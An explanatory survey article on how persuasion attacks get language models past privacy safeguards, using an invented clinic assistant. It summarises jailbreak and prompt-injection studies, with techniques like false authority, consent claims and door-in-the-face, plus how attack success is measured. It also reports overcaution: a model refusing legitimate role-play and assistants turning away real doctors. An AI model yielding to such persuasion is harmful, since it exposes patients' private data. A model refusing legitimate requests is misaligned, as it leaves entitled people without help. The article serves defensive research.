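# Persuasion attacks on the privacy safeguards of language models

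## What a privacy safeguard is and what it means to persuade a model past it

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Companies, hospitals and individuals now use these models as assistants that answer messages, read files and act for a user, which gives the models access to personal information. A privacy safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from disclosing or misusing that information. A persuasion attack is a readable message that gives the model a reason, true or false, to set the safeguard aside. It most closely resembles a confidence trick in which a caller talks a receptionist into reading out a file.

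Suppose a clinic runs an assistant, built on a language model, that can look up a patient's test result but has been told to share it only with the patient and the treating doctor. A stranger asks for the result, and the assistant declines. The stranger then asks again, saying that she is covering for the treating doctor tonight, that the patient has agreed, or that the patient is in danger. The patient, the result and the rule haven't changed, but the assistant now has a reason why sharing the result might be right.

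### Where the information sits and what protects it

Some personal information is stored in the model itself. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and pieces of the training text can be recovered from them. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which researchers extracted large amounts of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by repeatedly querying it with different opening words. Other studies in the review found that models gave out full names, addresses and phone numbers. An administrator cannot restrict access to a single phone number within the weights. Apart from keeping such data out of training, the usual protection is trained refusal, in which developers train the model further on examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers until it declines certain requests.

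The clinic's test result almost certainly reaches the model another way, as text that arrives while it works. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists the routes: the user's prompt, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, memory that persists between sessions, and the output of tools (programs the model can call, such as a database search). In *PrivDrift* (2026), secrets that a user had mentioned early in a conversation remained recoverable after the subject had changed. Leakage fell at some conversation lengths, but not consistently enough to count as protection.

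The operator usually writes a policy for this sort of information, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, such as the clinic's rule. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and Yang, 2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which a model with a privacy policy and a task talks with a second model that probes for both the details the task requires and the details the policy protects. The leading models withheld over 99% of the protected details, and smaller ones did noticeably worse. So a written policy can protect information well, at least against the attack strategies in that benchmark.

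An output filter checks the model's answer before it leaves the system. The simplest kind looks for patterns, such as the format of an identity number. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a matching pattern does not prove a violation, since doctors may share patients' records for treatment. A filter that blocks every test result also keeps those results from the treating doctor. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) finds the opposite error as well, where tools that mask listed words miss sensitive content in unexpected forms. That paper studied what users send to a model's provider, but a word list has the same weakness when it checks the model's answers. An attacker cannot persuade a pattern matcher, but may be able to persuade a filter that is itself a language model if the attacker's message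 is part of its input.

An access restriction keeps information from the model unless a condition is met. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes one such design, AirGapAgent, which limits an assistant to the data its task requires. In the clinic, the database would release the result only to a session logged in as the patient or the doctor.

Trained refusal and written policy are open to argument because the model applies them by interpreting text. The clinic's rule names the treating doctor, so the assistant has to decide whether the writer is that doctor. If the only evidence is what the writer has typed, the writer controls the evidence. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a short proof of this difficulty, which can be applied to the clinic. Suppose the same message could come from the doctor or from an impostor, and nothing the assistant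 can check tells the two apart. It must then disclose with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It wrongly refuses the doctor with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly serves the impostor with probability *p*, so training can change *p* but cannot reduce the sum of the two error rates, which is always 1.

A check that separates the cases, such as a login, a question to the patient or a look at the duty roster, can shrink it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that indistinguishable cases may not always exist, depending on which checks a system has. Their experiments concern an assistant that sends e-mails without permission, not one that gives away private data.

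An access restriction is a check of this kind placed outside the model. If the stranger's session lacks the doctor's login, the database returns nothing, and the assistant has nothing to disclose however convincing the story is. The restriction no longer protects the data once the assistant has retrieved it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* points out that permission to read information does not imply permission to pass it on. *Capable but Careless* (2026) measured leakage by agents that operate a user's applications and can see calendars and private notes. Among agents that completed their tasks about equally well, leakage differed by more than 80 percentage points. A restriction also fails if the assistant decides who gets access. If the clinic's database releases records whenever the assistant reports that the writer is a doctor, the stranger only has to convince the assistant.

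### Contextual integrity

The clinic's rule is easy to state because it names two people, but most requests come with no such rule. A model, or a researcher scoring its answers, then needs some account of which disclosures are wrong. The usual account is contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting. Nissenbaum (2004) proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which older theories had not explained satisfactorily. *The danger of contextual integrity*, an article critical of the theory, describes it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

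On this view, people can disclose information and still have privacy. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, holds that people don't trade privacy away when tax authorities require them to reveal their earnings or landlords expect details of their finances, because both flows are appropriate. But colleagues who ask each other about salaries break a norm. Norms belong to social settings such as health care or education, each with its own roles and purposes. They may be unwritten, and they vary over time and between cultures. Attackers can exploit this by appealing to local custom.

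A complete norm specifies five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent or professional confidentiality. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, stress that leaving out any of the five parameters makes the verdict inconclusive. Sending a test result to a doctor, for example, could be good care or a serious breach, depending on whose doctor she is and why she received it.

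The table applies the parameters to the clinic. Its right-hand column lists, by type, the false claims that could make the stranger's request look permitted.

| Parameter | Permitted flow | The stranger's request | What an attack may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic's assistant | The same | That the assistant only forwards what a doctor has already released |
| Recipient | The treating doctor | An unknown person | That the writer is the doctor or a stand-in |
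| Data subject | The patient | The same | That the result is the writer's own |
| Type of information | A test result | The same | That it is a routine administrative detail |
| Transmission principle | Confidentially, for treatment | None | That the patient has consented |

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian read many known attacks this way, as attempts to supply a false parameter value that would make the action appropriate if it were true. They distinguish these from attacks that challenge the norm without falsifying any parameters. For example, the stranger might admit that she is not the doctor and that nobody has consented, but argue that withholding the information will harm the patient. The assistant then has to judge whether to make an exception to the ordinary rule, which is sometimes the right choice.

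Researchers can also isolate what a model responds to by varying one parameter at a time. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally* (2026) uses a case in which a colleague knows about Jordan's chronic illness and Jordan has given permission to share it. The paper changes only the person asking, who may be a consulting specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist.

Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, went further and let the request develop in conversation. One language model played a character who held an identity number, a bank account number or a home address, and another played a character who tried to obtain it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the holder always shared the information when the rightful recipient needed it, and always withheld it when nothing called for it and the asker had no relevant role. But holders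 often disclosed it when a real process required the information and the wrong person asked, as when a student was owed a refund and a fellow student, rather than the billing office, asked for the bank details. All four models in the main comparison disclosed information in situations of this kind. In the clinic, the equivalent would be a message from someone who knows that a patient has a genuine referral to a specialist but does not work for the specialist.

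The characters in that study were guarding their own data rather than following an employer's policy. The situations also differed in several ways, so the need alone may not explain the disclosures. The study is still a useful warning that a persuasive reason may be partly true.

In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, showed the opposite failure. It refused to play the characters and called the set-up a social engineering attack, even where a university worker legitimately needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. Ebead and colleagues report these refusals separately because declining a simulation differs from a character declining a request. Under contextual integrity, though, a clinic assistant that turns away the treating doctor has also failed. Researchers often overlook this. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works that apply the theory to language models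 and judged that eight replaced its idea of appropriate flow with something narrower, such as leakage of sensitive data or compliance with a statute.

### What counts as persuasion

A persuasion attack works through the meaning of its message, unlike several other ways of getting past a safeguard. Real attacks often combine persuasion with these other methods.

An attacker can disguise the text of a request to hide it from the safeguard, by misspelling words, splitting them with punctuation or encoding them. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) explains that safety training covers only some forms of text, so a request in a form far from the training data may get past the safeguard. The disguise gives the model no reason to comply. In plain words, the message would be the same bare request that the clinic's assistant had already declined, whereas a persuasive message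 remains persuasive when paraphrased.

Machine-optimised strings come from a program that tries many variations and keeps whatever makes the target model comply. The result is often nonsense text attached to a request, which is not persuasion. But the same kind of search can produce ordinary prose. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) cites AutoDAN, an automated method that produces readable attacks. Text that gives the model a reason to comply is a persuasion attack, whether a person or a program wrote it.

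Planted commands, which researchers call prompt injection, reach the model inside material that it reads for another purpose, such as a web page or an e-mail. A referral letter to the clinic might contain a hidden line that orders the assistant to send the result to an outside address, without giving a reason. If the letter instead contains a passing remark that the patient has agreed to share results with the sender, the planted text is also an attempt to persuade the model.

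Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian show how hard such remarks are to detect. They wrote pairs of business e-mails that differed only in one clause, which either claimed that an assistant already had authority to reply or made a neutral request. They then tested whether two filters from Meta, built to spot planted commands, could tell the versions apart across 8,400 e-mails. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They had access only to the e-mail, not to what the user had permitted, so no filter in that position could have checked whether the claim was true.

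Classification schemes differ on what counts as persuasion. Giarrusso and colleagues asked 48 students to attack Minerva-7B, an Italian model with 7 billion parameters, on nine tasks, among them inducing privacy violations and extracting a hidden word. They sorted the techniques in the 1,364 resulting conversations into seven families. Persuasion is one family, while role play and claims of administrator privileges fall under others. But a claim of administrator privileges gives the model a reason to comply, so for the clinic it counts as a persuasion attack. Typing the request in capital letters, which the scheme also lists as a way to simulate authority, does not count because it gives no such reason.

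Many leaks involve no persuasion. Du and colleagues give the example of an assistant that drafts an e-mail to a man's manager and mentions that the man is talking to other employers.

### Disclosure, assistance and changed judgement

A successful persuasion attack can have three different outcomes, and studies often report them together as one kind of failure.

The model may disclose a secret it holds, as when the clinic's assistant releases the result. POLAR-Bench and *PrivDrift* both measure this. In *PrivDrift*, stronger persuasion did not always increase leakage. High-pressure requests reduced it for GPT-OSS-120B but raised it to its highest level for Qwen3-VL-235B.

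The model may instead help someone invade a third person's privacy without holding any secret about that person. Suppose the stranger gives up on the clinic and asks a general chatbot to work out the patient's illness from her public posts. Du and colleagues describe an early study in which GPT-4 inferred personal attributes from people's online comments about as well as human analysts did. Restricting access to the clinic's records doesn't help here because the posts are already public, so much depends on whether the chatbot refuses. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) explores such requests with 55 prompts that use devices such as fictional settings, false premises and appeals to professional authority. Because it is an exploratory case study, it is better suited to showing that a type of request can work than to estimating how often it does.

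Persuasion may also change a model's judgement of what is private. For example, its answer to whether a clinic may give test results to an employer may change from no to yes after some argument, even though no results have been disclosed. The closest evidence in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) concerns facts, not privacy. Persuasive messages moved models towards false statements, and the best strategy depended on the statement. An appeal to authority worked on some, but a large number of plausible arguments worked better on GPT-4o for a claim about the official language of a British artists' society. These results don't show whether judgements about privacy shift in the same way.

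An assistant can also disclose private information while still judging the privacy norm correctly. If it mistakes the stranger for the treating doctor, it may release the result but still answer correctly that strangers have no right to it. If the stranger instead convinces it that clinics in her country share results freely, it is wrong about the norm even though it knows who the recipient is. A login check would not correct its answer the next time someone asks what the norm is.

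## How persuasion strategies are classified and compared

The stranger at the clinic can claim to hold a certain job, to have consent, or to be facing an emergency. She can also flatter or pressure the assistant. Researchers classify such messages using schemes drawn mostly from the study of persuasion between people, then test which types work best on language models. The schemes overlap and sometimes use the same term for different strategies, so two experiments on "reciprocity" may have tested quite different messages.

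### Three schemes from the study of persuasion

The best-known scheme comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who drew it from experiments and from watching salespeople, fundraisers and other professional persuaders at work. It has seven principles:

- Authority: people tend to follow those they take to be experts or officials.
- Commitment: people try to act consistently with what they have already said or agreed to.
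- Liking: people prefer to help those they like, and praise or similarity makes liking more likely.
- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return favours.
- Scarcity: people value things more when they are in short supply.
- Social proof: people judge how to behave by looking at what others do.
- Unity: people favour those with whom they share an identity, such as family.

Some works, including *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare*, use Cialdini's older list of six principles, to which he later added unity.

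The principles describe why people comply, so each experimenter must decide how to express them in a message. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of 30 models, represents scarcity with a sentence about an approaching deadline, and authority with a claim that the legal department has already approved the request. The claim about legal approval could equally count as a claim about permission.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, made a much more detailed list of 40 techniques. (To jailbreak a model is to get it to do something its safety training should prevent.) They reviewed research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, and traced each technique to one or more of 20 works. Each technique has a name, a definition and an example in which someone urges a smoker to quit. They report grouping the techniques into 13 broader strategies,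 but their table has 15 headings.

They class 31 of the techniques as ethical, including logical appeal and storytelling, and nine as unethical, including threats and misrepresentation. A technique counts as unethical if it has negative effects on the person it persuades. This test fits privacy poorly because the attacker persuades the assistant, but the harm falls on the patient.

The finer list, from Zeng and colleagues, splits some of Cialdini's principles into separate techniques. Scarcity becomes two, one for short supply and one for time pressure. Commitment becomes three, including foot-in-the-door, where a small request prepares the way for a larger one, and door-in-the-face, where the persuader asks for too much, is refused and then asks for less. Zeng and colleagues also use "reciprocity" to mean adapting to the other party's style of language. Cialdini's reciprocity, the returning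 of a kindness, seems to belong under a technique they call "favor".

Giarrusso and colleagues, whose students attacked the Italian model Minerva-7B, condensed Zeng and colleagues' strategies into six classes, drawing also on other research and on the conversations they had collected. The classes cover:

- logic, evidence and figures
- authority and norms
- emotion, reciprocity and commitment
- repetition of the same instruction
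- urgency and scarcity
- threats and other coercion

Bare repetition gives the model no new reason to comply, so it isn't a persuasion attack in the sense used here.

These six classes make up one family, persuasion, in a wider classification of jailbreaks. Some messages that Cialdini or Zeng and colleagues would call persuasion fall into other families. Approaching a request by small steps, which the classification calls "incremental poisoning", and using a false premise both belong to a family of attacks that manipulate the context of the conversation. Claiming that a request serves academic research falls under impersonation and fictional scenarios.

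Assigning real messages to such classes is difficult. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques used in 91 conversations in which an attack had succeeded, with the attacked model's final answer removed. On average, it recovered 22% of the hand-labeled families, and 26% when the prompt included the classification. For narrower classes, such as the six kinds of persuasion, it recovered 14% and 20%. The students combined techniques in most conversations, which probably made the task harder. A family's success rate therefore also partly reflects the other techniques used with it.

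### Sorting attacks by what they change in the information flow

All three schemes sort messages mainly by how they influence the listener. For privacy, it also matters whether the attacker's claim, if true, would make the disclosure acceptable. Contextual integrity can be used to record this. Using it this way extends Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's reading of attacks as false parameter values. It is an aid to analysis here and has not had the testing a taxonomy would need.

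A message may change who appears to receive the information, as when the stranger says she is standing in for the doctor. It may also change what the patient appears to have consented to, or which norm seems to apply, as when the stranger says that local clinics share results freely or that an emergency overrides the usual rule. Flattery and pressure change none of these. A fuller classification would add classes for the data subject and the type of information.

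The table sorts the stranger's possible messages under each scheme.

| The stranger's message, by type | Cialdini | Zeng and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | What it changes in the flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be standing in for the doctor | Authority | Misrepresentation | Authority and norms | Recipient |
| Claims that the patient has agreed | No clear place | False information | False fact (outside persuasion) | Consent |
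| Claims that local clinics share results freely | Social proof | Social proof | Authority and norms | Norm |
| Claims that the patient is in immediate danger | Scarcity | Time pressure | Urgency and scarcity | Norm |
| Mentions that she is in a hurry herself | Scarcity | Time pressure | Urgency and scarcity | Nothing |
| Praises the assistant | Liking | Complimenting | Emotion, reciprocity and commitment | Nothing |
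| Starts with a harmless question | Commitment | Foot-in-the-door | Incremental poisoning (outside persuasion) | Nothing |

Some of these placements are debatable. The message about danger, for instance, is also an emotional appeal. But danger and hurry are in the same class in the three older schemes, even though a real emergency may justify the clinic in giving the result to someone who can help and hurry never does. Consent, which often decides whether a disclosure is acceptable, has no obvious place among Cialdini's principles.

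The flow classes also show how to check each kind of claim. A login can verify a claim about the recipient, asking the patient can verify a claim of consent, and asking the clinic's management can verify a claim about the norm. Flattery needs no check, because the assistant should give the same answer whether or not the praise is sincere.

### What the comparative experiments found

Zeng and colleagues tested their 40 techniques on models that are now several generations old, so their success rates are out of date. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite plain requests persuasively. They then used it to rewrite 42 harmful requests, drawn from 14 risk categories, 20 times with each technique, for a total of 33,600 messages. They counted a rewrite as successful only if GPT-4 gave the model's answer the highest score on a five-point harmfulness scale.

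The target model, also GPT-3.5, blocked the plain requests but not all of the rewritten ones. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some risk categories, while threats were generally less effective. The ranking varied with the type of request. Logical appeal worked well on requests for unauthorised legal advice but less well on political campaigning, where negative emotional appeals did better than they did on legal advice.

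In a second experiment with 50 harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 92% of them against GPT-4 and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), and on 94% against GPT-3.5. Each request got up to 10 trials, and each trial went through up to 40 techniques until one worked, so an attack counted as successful if any one of up to 400 messages worked. If every message had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 400 would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. Attempts on the same request are not independent, but the calculation shows how messages that rarely work can still produce a high success rate. However, the attack succeeded on none of the 50 requests against Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2 in three trials.

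Zeng and colleagues tried each technique in a single message, and they acknowledge that some techniques depend on a conversation. Door-in-the-face, for example, needs a refusal first. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested the full sequence on nine models with 60 questions, each asking for one negative opinion about a type of real institution. The model first refused an extreme version of the question and then received the ordinary one.

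On Claude Opus 5, compliance rose from 29.3% when Jordan asked directly to 65.8% when Jordan asked after a larger request had been refused. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.8% to 43.3%. The technique raised compliance on four of the five Anthropic models and lowered it on the fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5. On all nine models, compliance was lower when the refused request was on an unrelated topic than when it was on a related one, so the retreat to a smaller request made some difference on each of them. One can therefore predict little from a label such as "door-in-the-face" without knowing the model and carrying out the steps.

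The two largest experiments on Cialdini's principles come from a group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania that includes Cialdini. The first, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 28,000 conversations that asked it to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) identifies the substance as the anaesthetic lidocaine. Each persuasive message had a closely matched control. In the authority test, for example, both messages said that someone had given an assurance that the model would help, but that person was a famous AI developer in the persuasive message and a man with no knowledge of AI in the control. The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those with persuasion.

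The controls let the group calculate uplift, which is the success rate with persuasion minus the success rate for the same request made neutrally. Without the controls, some of the measured effect might come from longer or friendlier wording.

In the second study, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models generate a stretch of reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked for help in making six regulated substances, one from each of six pharmacological categories. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version of the message:

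3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 = 126,000 conversations

A language model graded each answer as no, partial or full compliance. Two human raters checked the grading, and their ratings correlated well with the model's (about 0.73), though Dolan reports that they checked only 70 conversations. Overall compliance, which Dolan says includes partial answers, rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

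The table shows the rates by principle. The 2025 columns cover only the insult request, and the 2026 columns combine results across the three models and six substances.

| Principle | 2025 control | 2025 persuasion | 2025 uplift (points) | 2026 control | 2026 persuasion | 2026 uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% | 72% | 40 | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 19% | 100% | 81 | 47% | 83% | 36 |
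| Liking | 28% | 50% | 22 | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 12% | 23% | 11 | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 13% | 85% | 72 | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 90% | 96% | 6 | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 2% | 47% | 45 | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each principle. The control rates also differ widely. Social proof added only 6 points in 2025, but its control message already succeeded 90% of the time, so it couldn't have added more than 10.

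The wording also changed between the studies. In 2025 the scarcity message said outright that the model had 60 seconds to help. Newer models tended to recognise such tactics, and the researchers told Dolan that compliance fell sharply when they did. The researchers therefore placed the time limit among routine technical details, where it looked less artificial. Scarcity's uplift fell from 72 points to 9, but the two figures come from different messages as well as different models and requests.

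In the 2026 results, persuasion increased compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The pooled increase for unity was 22 percentage points, but single cases could be far larger. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about one steroid 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% when the asker was "your sister".

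The overall uplift fell from about 39 points in 2025 to 16 in 2026. Knowledge at Wharton takes this as a sign that newer models are harder to persuade. That may well be right, but the comparison can't establish it because the first study also used an easier request, the insult. The choice of substances matters too, because the researchers picked ones that the models neither always refused nor always explained, which left room for persuasion to have an effect. Persuasion might have no effect on requests that a model always refuses.

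The 2025 study *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* tested whether different models respond to different principles of persuasion. An uncensored model rewrote 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test collection, seven times each, once for each of Cialdini's principles. The study then tried the rewrites on six openly available models. Success rates for the plain requests ranged from 0.8% on Microsoft's Phi-4 to 21.4% on DeepSeek-R1. With persuasion, they ranged from 27.7% on Llama 2 to 71.7% on Vicuna, an older open model. Part of the increase comes from extra attempts, because a request counted as a success if any of its seven rewrites worked, while the plain version had only one attempt.

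To compare persuasion principles, the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful information it contained, then averaged the scores for each principle and model. Scarcity had the highest average for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority for Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity for DeepSeek-R1. Authority had the lowest average for Llama 3, and reciprocity had the lowest for the other five models. The researchers call these rankings "persuasive fingerprints". The rankings are based on one set of requests and one rewriting model, and a different set of rewrites might change them.

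The measured effect of commitment can depend heavily on how it is tested. It had the largest uplift in both Wharton studies, where the model first granted a smaller request and then received the larger one. In the fingerprint study, where commitment was a rewrite of a single message, it ranked fifth or sixth of seven for every model. The studies also used different models, so the test format may not explain the whole difference, but a single message gives the model no earlier action to be consistent with. Reciprocity was weak in all three studies.

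### What harmful requests can tell us about privacy

These experiments mostly tested harmful or objectionable requests, such as drug synthesis, insults and damaging opinions. None of the results above for individual principles comes from testing whether a model would release private information it held about someone.

The challenge run by Giarrusso and colleagues comes closest, because inducing privacy violations was one of its nine tasks. Students succeeded in 36 of the 250 conversations in which they used persuasion (14.4%) and in 7 of the 110 in which they used no technique (6.4%). But these figures combine all nine tasks, and the students chose their own methods. The researchers later compared how well GPT-5 detected successful attacks on each task, but they left out privacy for lack of data.

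Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a sister the instructions that it mostly refused to give a stranger, although the relationship had almost no bearing on whether the instructions were safe to give. Developers also use safety training to make models refuse requests for personal data, so similar social details probably affect those refusals at least somewhat. This is a good reason to test persuasion on private data, but the size of the effect and the order of the principles could both be different there.

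The difference arises partly because the right answer at the clinic depends on who is asking. A drug recipe is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so the Wharton group could count every increase in compliance as a failure. At the clinic, low compliance could mean that the assistant also turns away real doctors. A fair test of how an assistant handles claims of authority in requests for private data therefore needs both true and false claims.

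The safeguard may differ too. The Wharton messages worked against refusals that developers had trained into the models, whereas the clinic's assistant also has a written rule specifying who may see the result. Such a rule could make the assistant harder to persuade, because it leaves the assistant less to judge. But an attacker who learns what the rule contains could also use it to choose which claim to make.

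Jordan's study offers direct evidence that a technique that works on one kind of request may not work on another. Besides the questions about institutions, Jordan tested door-in-the-face on requests from public safety benchmarks that the models sometimes refused. Many of these asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant on them. On Claude Opus 5, the technique had raised compliance by 36.5 points for opinions, but it lowered compliance by 13.3 points on the benchmark requests.

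## How the success of an attack is measured

The experiments on harmful requests report success in different ways. Zeng and colleagues' success rates allow many attempts per request, while Jordan's main results are differences between two rates. Studies of private data vary just as much in what they measure, and they also use different criteria for a leak.

### Rates and differences

The leakage rate is the share of trials in which the model discloses protected information:

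leakage rate = trials with a disclosure ÷ all trials

The attack success rate is a looser measure, because each study defines success for itself. Success may mean a disclosure, a detailed harmful answer or anything other than a refusal:

attack success rate = attacks that reach their goal ÷ all attacks

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, since the rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. For example, getting one patient's test result is one goal, however many messages the attacker sends.

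Neither rate shows what persuasion contributed, because a model may also leak when someone asks plainly. Uplift subtracts those leaks:

uplift = rate with persuasion − rate without it

In an invented example, researchers send a clinic's AI assistant 200 neutral requests for test results, all from people with no right to them, and it leaks results 20 times. They then send 200 requests with a false claim of authority added, and it leaks results 50 times. The leakage rate rises from 10% to 25%, an uplift of 15 percentage points.

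Another 400 requests would give slightly different totals, so the uplift needs a margin of error. The variance of a rate *p* measured over *n* trials is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variances of two independent rates add up:

standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/200) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 7.3 points, to either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 7.7 to 22.3 points. The claim of authority almost certainly had some effect, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

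Two other measures compare the same rates by division. The risk ratio is 25% ÷ 10% = 2.5, so the assistant leaks two and a half times as often. The odds ratio compares leaks with non-leaks in each group: (50 ÷ 150) ÷ (20 ÷ 180) = 3. Readers sometimes take an odds ratio of 3 to mean "three times as likely", which overstates the effect. Ratios can also make a tiny effect look large. A rise from 1 leak in 200 to 5 in 200 has a risk ratio of 5 but an uplift of only 2 points. Uplift can make a large effect look small when the neutral rate is already high, as in the Wharton group's first test of social proof. Readers can work out all three measures if a study reports both underlying rates.

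The calculation above treats the two sets of requests as independent. If the researchers send the same 200 requests in both versions, they can compare the two versions of each request, which usually gives a narrower interval. Suppose all 20 requests that caused a leak in the neutral version also caused one with the claim of authority. The claim then changed the outcome of 30 requests, all from no leak to a leak, and the interval narrows to about 10.1 to 19.9 points.

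### Why privacy needs a second score

An assistant that refuses every request has a leakage rate of zero and is useless. Zheng and colleagues therefore score each conversation twice. They label every attribute in a document, such as a phone number or a diagnosis, as protected, relevant to the task or neither, and then calculate:

privacy score = 1 − (protected attributes disclosed ÷ all protected attributes)

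utility score = task-relevant attributes shared ÷ all task-relevant attributes

A model that refuses everything scores 1 for privacy and 0 for utility. Zheng and colleagues base their ranking on the equally weighted average of the two scores, which is 0.5 for this model. A model that discloses everything also gets 0.5, so the average alone does not distinguish them. Real models can also favor privacy over utility. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) withheld about 98% of protected attributes but shared only about 75% of what the task required.

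Studies define "utility" differently. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of accidental leaks in workplace systems, uses "completeness" for the share of necessary facts that a system gathers and "utility" for whether it completes the task correctly. An assistant that passes on every fact a specialist needs could still fail on utility by booking the wrong appointment.

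A single sentence can also contain both useful and private details. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. They score the two details separately, so a system can get credit for sharing the time and still be charged with a violation for revealing the reason. They also check shared memory and the messages that AI agents send each other, where private information can reach the wrong person even if the final answer reveals none.

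### What counts as one leak

Researchers often probe for the same secret several times in one conversation, and the leak rate per probe does not determine the share of conversations that contain a leak. Suppose they use three probes, and each gets a leak in 30% of conversations. If the same conversations leak every time, the share is 30%. If no conversation leaks more than once, it is 90%. If the probes succeed independently, it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

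The difference is also large in real data. In *PrivDrift*, Qwen3-VL-235B leaked in 37.5% of its answers but in 54.6% of conversations. The rate per answer is useful for measuring how well a particular message works, while the rate per conversation is closer to the risk for the data subject, who loses the secret the first time it leaks.

The choice of measure also matters for longer conversations. *Loose Lips* (2026) measured leakage between AI agents over six turns. The rate per turn was highest in the first turn or two and then fell for almost every model. But a cumulative rate, which counts a conversation as leaking from its first leak onwards, can never fall. Long conversations could therefore look safer when measured by the rate per turn than by the cumulative rate.

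Researchers can also count leaks over a series of tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports an "ever-leakage" rate, which counts an attribute as leaked if it has been revealed at least once. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, the rate reached about 26% after 48 tasks. This was measured before the model received the additional privacy training that the paper proposes.

Comparisons between attacks are unreliable when each attack gets a different number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which a jailbreak scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and a rival method scored 31%. The researchers who ran the comparison had generated 392 answers to each request for the jailbreak and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but had generated only one answer per request for the rival method. The gap may come from the number of attempts rather than the quality of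 the methods.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The 20 and 50 leaks in the clinic example are the true totals, which researchers seldom know, because someone or something has to read all 400 answers. Suppose they use an LLM judge that catches 90% of leaks, which is its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, which makes its specificity 95%. On average, it would produce these results:

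| | 200 neutral requests | 200 with a claim of authority | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True leaks | 20 (10%) | 50 (25%) | 15 points |
| Leaks the judge catches | 18 | 45 | |
| Safe answers it wrongly flags | 9 | 7.5 | |
| Total flagged | 27 (13.5%) | 52.5 (26.25%) | 12.75 points |

The measured uplift shrinks to 12.75 points and the risk ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.9. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula for a judge that marks answers right or wrong. It applies equally to leaks:

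measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

The last term is the same for both groups, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels it. The measured uplift is therefore the true uplift multiplied by 0.85 (0.90 + 0.95 − 1).

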